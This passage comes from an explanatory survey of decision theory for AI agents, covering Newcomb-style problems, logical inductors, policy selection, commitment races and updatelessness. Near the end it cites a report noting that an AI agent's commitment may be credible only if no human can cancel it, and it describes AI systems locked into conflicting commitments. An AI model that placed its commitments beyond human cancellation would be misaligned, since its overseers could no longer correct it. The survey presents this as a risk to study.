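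The theorem requires that, in the long run, no player regards its own move as evidence about the others' moves. This condition fails when one player is a much stronger predictor than the other. The post's example is a version of matching pennies in which the weaker player wants the coins to differ but also gets a small payoff if both show heads. The weaker player can fool the predictor only on the rare days when it explores, so it ends up playing heads nearly every time for the small payoff. This outcome is not a correlated equilibrium. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to one-sided games such as the $10 bet.

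Two identical players may also violate the condition, since each can take its own move as evidence of the other's. A reader asked whether the condition had been proved for any interesting case, such as symmetric players, and the post gives no such proof. Inductors that meet the condition can still do poorly. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they get 1 each, while two FairBots get 2 each.

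### Logics that block Löb's theorem

Another approach is to change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer applies to an agent's beliefs. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief. In most of them, an agent believes all the theorems of the logic, draws the obvious inferences, and believes that it has the beliefs it has (*positive introspection*). If the agent can also consider sentences about its own beliefs, these assumptions are enough to derive Löb's theorem with "believes" in place of "proves".

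The standard logic of belief then contradicts itself. It has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, so "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is a theorem. The agent believes this theorem, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom.

Ahrenbach's two logics drop positive introspection but keep the axioms that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent. The stronger logic also requires that an agent who believes P does not believe that it doesn't know P, while the weaker one requires only that the agent does not know that it doesn't know P. In both logics, an agent can believe "if I believe P, then P" without believing P.

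This blocks Löb's theorem but not every paradox of the same kind. The sentence "I do not know this sentence" still leads to a contradiction, even without positive introspection. If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know it, which is what the sentence claims. The logic has thus proved the sentence, and because the agent knows every theorem, the agent does know it. To stay consistent, Ahrenbach's logics would have to exclude some sentences about the agent's own knowledge, and Ahrenbach objects when defenders of the standard logics do the same.

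The paper contains no theorem about games and leaves open whether agents using these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such agents could not use FairBot's approach, because FairBot's cooperation with a copy of itself depends on Löb's theorem.

### Agents that predict themselves and each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own choices as coming from outside that environment. The paper's *embedded* agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so an agent's own behaviour can be evidence about other agents. For example, two copies of one program will probably act alike in similar situations.

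These agents use the evidential score. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies, each expects the other to do whatever it does itself, so both cooperate. The theorem about logical inductors assumes there is no such dependence, whereas Meulemans and colleagues include it in their definition of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's behaviour is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the others' choices. They prove that embedded agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each agent gives some initial probability to the universe it is in.

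A grain of truth is hard to arrange because an agent's true universe contains other agents that are just as complicated and are trying to predict that agent. An agent that considers every ordinary program as a hypothesis typically needs more computing power than any of those programs, so neither it nor its opponents are among the hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A reflective oracle may answer at random in cases that would otherwise be paradoxical. The agents can then have consistent beliefs about each other without having to prove that their own reasoning is sound.

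The equilibrium is subjective, so it does not guarantee that the agents do well. Bayesian learning corrects an agent's predictions about what it observes, but an agent does not observe the results of actions it never takes. Two agents that are not copies might defect in every round, each convinced that the other would also defect against a cooperator. Neither would ever test that belief, so they could remain in equilibrium even if it were false.

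## 2017 to 2026: committing before the reasoning is finished

An agent with a logical inductor's beliefs can still lose the million in Agent Simulates Predictor if it works out the forecast before it chooses. In 2017 Demski proposed that the agent make its main choice earlier, after a short computation, and keep to it even after thinking longer.

### Exploring in plain sight

The proposal grew out of a problem with random exploration, which shows an agent only what happens when it acts unexpectedly. *Predictable Exploration*, a forum post from autumn 2017, discusses whether an agent could explore in a way that others can foresee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that explores predictably gets exploited when it tries cooperating, so it learns to defect.

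The post's remedy is to try out policies instead of single actions. For example, NicerBot estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. With the payoffs used earlier, an opponent that cooperates with probability q against a player that matches that probability gets 1 + q on average, so it does best to cooperate every time. A shrewd opponent might do better still by defecting until the agent learns to be even nicer, a problem the post doesn't solve.

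If the agent can foresee its own exploration, it knows which policy it is about to follow, and its estimates for all the others become unreliable. The post therefore lets an inductor that has run for only a short time choose the policy. The exploration has to be unpredictable only to this early inductor, so anything that computes for longer, including the predictor, can foresee it.

### Policy selection in Newcomb's problem

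Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, posted in December 2017, turns this into a decision procedure. Suppose the agent can run its inductor for n days. It first runs the inductor to day f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n, and uses that day's prices to choose a policy. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later prices and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to day n and takes the action the policy returns.

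In Demski's version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor is also an inductor. It stops well before day n and fills the opaque box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. Suppose the predictor can run for 10,000 days, the agent can run for a million, and the agent chooses its policy on day 1,000.

1. On day 1,000 the agent does not know the forecast. It has learned from smaller versions of the problem that a policy of one-boxing goes with a full box, so it values that policy at about $1,000,000 and a policy of two-boxing at about $1,000.
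2. It chooses to one-box whatever the later prices are.
3. The predictor has time to follow the agent's first 1,000 days. It sees the choice and fills the box.
4. The agent runs on to day 1,000,000 and can now work out that the box is full. Its policy makes no use of this, and it takes one box.

The agent can earn slightly more, about $1,000,050 on average, by one-boxing with a probability just above 95%, if the predictor cannot foresee the individual choices. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point by which the agent lowers its probability of one-boxing costs it $10,000 and gains it $10, so it should one-box every time.

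The designer has to pick f, which alone determines when the agent chooses. On day 5 the agent would be relying on prices little better than initial guesses, while by day 20,000 it would already know the forecast and would two-box. Demski wanted the agent to choose after its beliefs became sensible but before the damaging information arrived, but had no principled way to find that point and called the method a "dirty trick".

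The trick does work on several other problems, including the scandal example, in which the evidential agent pays the researcher. An agent that selects a policy before any message arrives can calculate that refusing costs $600,000 on average (0.4% of $150 million). Paying costs the same $600,000 plus $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, so the agent chooses to refuse.

Sometimes no choice of f makes the agent commit early enough. Demski imagines a designer who runs an agent only after predicting that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never have existed, so it should commit to planting them before it knows whether it exists. But if its axioms already describe it, or if it has sense data from the start, it knows that it exists before it chooses anything.

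Policy selection also fails on Troll Bridge, according to an argument that Demski credits mainly to Eisenstat and had not checked in detail. A smaller f only delays the failure, because as long as f keeps growing, the early inductor eventually finds the Löb argument and does not cross.

One reader suggested adding levels, so that a very early inductor decides how a slightly later one will choose the policy. Martín Soto, a researcher who later worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra levels protect better against harmful information but leave the ultimate decision to an inductor that knows even less. Soto thought no general solution exists, because an agent could place the cutoff correctly only if it already knew which information it wanted to act on.

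### Why an agent that needs proofs has no such moment

The discussion under *Predictable Exploration* explains why a proof-based agent probably cannot use the same method. Suppose the predictor has limited time to search for a proof in PA+1 that the agent one-boxes, and fills the box if it finds one. The agent reasons in PA and has far more time.

The agent does well if its designer makes it stop after a very short search. It can then prove that if it one-boxes, there is a short proof of this, which the predictor will find. It only has to know that the proof exists, so it does not need to trust PA+1. But this agent stops early in every problem, including those where thinking longer would help.

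A better agent would decide for itself when to stop. It would have to reason: "If I one-box now, the predictor can prove it and I get $1,000,000. If I keep thinking, the predictor can't prove what I'll do, and I get at most $1,000." The agent must reason this way early enough for the predictor to follow its choice, but late enough to have verified that the predictor reaches no false conclusions within its time limit. Without that verification, the agent cannot rule out that it will keep thinking, take both boxes and find $1,000,000 in one of them because the predictor "proved" that it would one-box.

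The bounded Löb theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about its own short proofs, makes it very unlikely that any moment meets both conditions. The comment does not spell out why, but the reasoning is presumably this:

1. PA+1 contains PA. If the agent could show that the predictor's proofs are right up to some length k, it would have shown the same about PA's own proofs concerning its choice.
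2. Suppose it had one general argument for this that covered every k. PA would then prove "if there is a proof of at most k characters that I one-box, then I one-box". By the bounded Löb theorem, PA would prove that the agent one-boxes for every large k.
3. The same argument would prove that it two-boxes. So if PA is consistent, there is no such general argument.
4. For one particular k, the agent could still check every candidate proof. The number of candidates grows exponentially with k, so the check would finish long after the predictor had run out of time.

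This doesn't prove impossibility, because someone might find a quicker check for a particular k. The bounded PrudentBot still needs the same kind of shortcut.

A logical inductor is in a better position because it can come to trust a stronger theory without a proof. It therefore probably goes through a period when it already trusts the predictor and the predictor can still predict it. Nobody has calculated when that period would begin or how long it would last.

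### Logical time

Demski's *Logical Time* (2018) provides a vocabulary for these cases. If a chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that it loses and makes another move, the real move comes logically *after* the imagined game because it depends on how that game turned out. Likewise, an agent that predicts another puts itself logically after the other, even if it acts first in physical time. Demski offers the idea as an aid to intuition and advises against trying to define it formally.

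One rough model orders statements by the length of their shortest proofs. A predictor with a stronger theory can have a shorter proof of what the agent will do. This is why the agent and the predictor in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* can each seem to come after the other, the agent because it can search longer proofs and the predictor because it has stronger axioms. With logical inductors the two advantages merge into one, since an inductor that runs long enough learns what stronger theories would prove. An early inductor can still predict a later one well, but always has some chance of being wrong.

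Deciding later helps in ampeh, where either player wins by foreseeing the other's jump. In Chicken and the demand game, deciding earlier helps, because a player who foresees an aggressive move does best to give way. A reader of *Predictable Exploration* added a more general reason to decide early: a player who does so can always choose to wait, but one who decides late cannot go back and decide earlier.

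### Commitment races

If both players see this, each will want to commit first, and can do so by thinking less. Kokotajlo (2019) named this danger in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, which concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such agents give in to a credible threat, however it came about, and make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to.

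The payoffs for Chicken show how two reasonable drivers can end up crashing. Suppose each can either commit at once to going straight, or wait. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has committed, and two drivers who wait will both swerve and get 3 each. Let q be the probability one driver assigns to the other waiting. For that driver, committing is worth 4q and waiting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so committing is better whenever q is above one half. If both drivers put q at 0.6, they value committing at 2.4 and waiting at 2.2, so both commit and both get 0.

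With more thought, each driver might have realized that the other was reasoning in the same way. But if a driver is known to keep thinking and to respond to what it finds, the other driver gains by committing first.

Commitments meant as protection can also conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each later treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and neither can back down.

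A commitment has no effect on a player that never finds out about it, so a driver in a game of Chicken might put on a blindfold to avoid seeing the other driver throw away the steering wheel. The blindfold protects the first driver only if the second expects it. If the second driver wrongly thinks the first is watching, the second will still throw away the wheel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. If two parties are dividing $10 and an even split is fair, an agent that faces a demand for $6 can accept it with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other party then averages just under $5 and gains nothing by asking for more. The agent would accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9, so in the demand game the human would have no reason to write 9.

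The rule can cost the agent money. Against a player who has already committed to $9 and will not respond to anything, the agent averages about $0.56, when it could have had $1 by giving in. If the two sides disagree about what is fair, and one sincerely thinks it deserves $6, the deal falls through about one time in six. Soto raised the further problem that the other player could have its own rule for punishing agents with a different idea of fairness, so each player would be using its rule to try to make the other adapt. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, doubted that there is a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that something basic was unresolved and said the rule described a property the solution should have, not a way to derive it.

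### Is two-boxing against a weak predictor a mistake?

Early commitment is a remedy only if the agent that two-boxes has made a mistake. Demski and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in September 2019 about whether it has.

Kosoy's approach judges agents by what they can learn from experience. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, a patient agent learns that one-boxing leads to full boxes, so it one-boxes. If the predictor analyses only the agent's code rather than its behaviour, the agent learns to two-box. Kosoy was not convinced that this second case is a fair problem, and had once joked about a "predictor" with a single line of code telling it to defect and a comment saying that it defects only because it knows the other player will.

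Demski asked about an impatient agent that rarely meets the predictor. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, two-boxing gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 at the next meeting. That is worthwhile only if the agent values a dollar at the next meeting at less than a tenth of a cent today. Kosoy answered that such an agent *should* two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later.

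Demski accepted this for a predictor whose first forecast is fixed or random. But suppose the agent and the predictor have each other's code and some time to think before they first meet, and the predictor is already likely to be right. An agent disposed to one-box then gets more even in the first round, so impatience cannot justify two-boxing. The same applies to an agent's last encounter with a predictor, when no future reward is left to encourage one-boxing.

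Kosoy objected that an agent much stronger than its predictor could work out the forecast and do the opposite, so one cannot also assume the forecast is reliable. Demski replied that the agent *could* do this but has no reason to. Kosoy also asked how the agent would learn, on the first round, that the predictor was reliable. Demski suggested that it spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, where it could discover that deciding early gets better results.

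Kosoy sketched a model in which the predictor simulates the agent and succeeds unless the agent runs programs that take too much computation to simulate. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor cooperates too, and it settles on cooperating. The decision not to think too hard thus becomes part of what the agent chooses, which earlier readers of the puzzle had also wanted. The model doesn't resolve the case in which the agent has no similar problems to learn from.

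They also discussed how long a commitment should last. Kosoy thought it had to expire after some finite time, which the agent might choose for itself. Demski listed other options, including one in which the agent names an ordinal and must name a smaller one at every step, much as Mennen's agents do when they design successors. Demski was troubled that a longer commitment is not always better, because an agent that waits too long to use what it has learned does worse.

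### Keeping to the starting beliefs

An updateless agent commits as early as possible, by always following the policy that looked best under its *prior*, the beliefs it started with. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays after tails, even though paying can no longer benefit it.

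Defenders of this approach sometimes suggest that sufficiently capable agents will avoid commitment races by being updateless. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that updatelessness only moves the problem into the prior. The two drivers with q at 0.6 can both be perfectly updateless and still crash, because each follows the policy its prior favours. An agent that responded to what it learned would avoid the crash, but others could then steer it by committing first.

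Yudkowsky answered that an updateless agent has no need to fear information, because it reacts to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that before it knows the facts, the earlier self must still decide which of them may influence later actions, and it can get this wrong.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates how badly a prior can mislead an agent. It describes an agent that starts out giving a 50% chance to living in a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on new information in the ordinary way. The agent lives on Earth and can see that it does, but it still refuses every counterfactual mugging there because, under its prior, the lizards' reward is worth more than the gains from accepting. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, and a broad prior is likely to contain some possibilities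 of this kind.

In another of Demski's examples, the predictor in the counterfactual mugging returns every week and reuses the result of the original coin toss. Under the agent's prior, paying is worth $4,950 each week, so the updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it knows does not exist. Many people who would pay once hesitate at this, and more so if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

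Demski imagines a defender of fixed priors who argues that an agent has no better standard than its own prior, and that it passes up a gain in the actual world only when the prior provides a good reason. Demski replies that a reason based on the prior may not be a good one. People often trust beliefs they cannot yet write down, such as those of a better-informed friend or their own later selves. An agent that is unsure which prior it should have can reasonably revise it.

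Under one possible rule, which Demski does not fully endorse, the agent uses a prior that lags behind its current beliefs but eventually takes in every fact. The agent would pay the weekly mugger for a while and then stop. The drawback is that a predictor who foresaw this would also stop paying the agent after heads. It is an open problem whether a fixed prior could be broad enough to learn from and still avoid the lizards.

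### Commitments that allow second thoughts

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a narrower kind of revision. Their agent keeps its prior when it sees ordinary evidence and replaces it only when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. It then adopts the prior it should have had at the start.

They use a game of Chicken in which Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent predicts her policy and makes the best reply. Alice plans to go straight whatever she sees, expecting the opponent to predict this and swerve. She then sees the opponent going straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are "crazy" and go straight regardless of her policy.

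Suppose Alice decides that she should have given crazy drivers a probability of 1/5 from the start. Always going straight is then worth −10 × 1/5 = −2. Swerving for any driver who goes straight is worth −1, because normal drivers will also go straight if she has that policy. Swerving is better whenever the probability of a crazy driver is above 1/10, so Alice swerves.

A normal opponent can exploit this by going straight to make Alice think of crazy drivers and give way. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a cautious variant that refuses to revise its plan whenever revising would make it exploitable. This Alice goes straight, and she gets −10 if the other driver really is crazy. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior, and they prefer the rule that is best by the revised prior, even though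 it can be exploited.

Alice loses because her world has enough crazy drivers to worry about, and her open-mindedness only lets her see this late. If she had known about crazy drivers all along and given them the same probability, she would have chosen the same policy, and normal drivers would still have gone straight. But Macé and colleagues note that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent could then have a reason to close its mind early, and the race to commit may return.

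### Conditional commitments in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on AI systems focuses more on the form of commitments than on their timing. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) reviews games in which players may commit before they act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate achieves nothing. Mutual cooperation becomes stable if each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other makes the same commitment, much as two CliqueBots do. This requires players to reveal their commitments or source code, which may be impractical, and commitments that designers wrote in different ways may be incompatible. The 2026 transparency experiments by Duclaux and colleagues are relevant to the first problem.

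Conditional commitments help less in Chicken, where the players disagree about which outcome to aim for. Each can make its concessions conditional on the other conceding more, which puts them back in a race to commit first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists incompatible commitments among the ways AI agents could come into conflict. It adds that a commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it, which gives people a reason to hand AI agents decisions they might otherwise have kept for themselves.

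Letting the players inspect each other does not reliably help either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reviews work on players that can simulate one another, and reports that this ability can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle but can also leave the players worse off by making new threats possible. The same review describes *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2022. These are limits on what players may commit to that are guaranteed not to harm anyone. For example, two drivers might agree to pay a fine instead of crashing if their commitments conflict. But a driver who expects only a fine has less reason to hold back. The other driver will want assurance that the agreement has not made the first driver's demands more aggressive, and to check this would have to work out what the first driver would have done without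 it.
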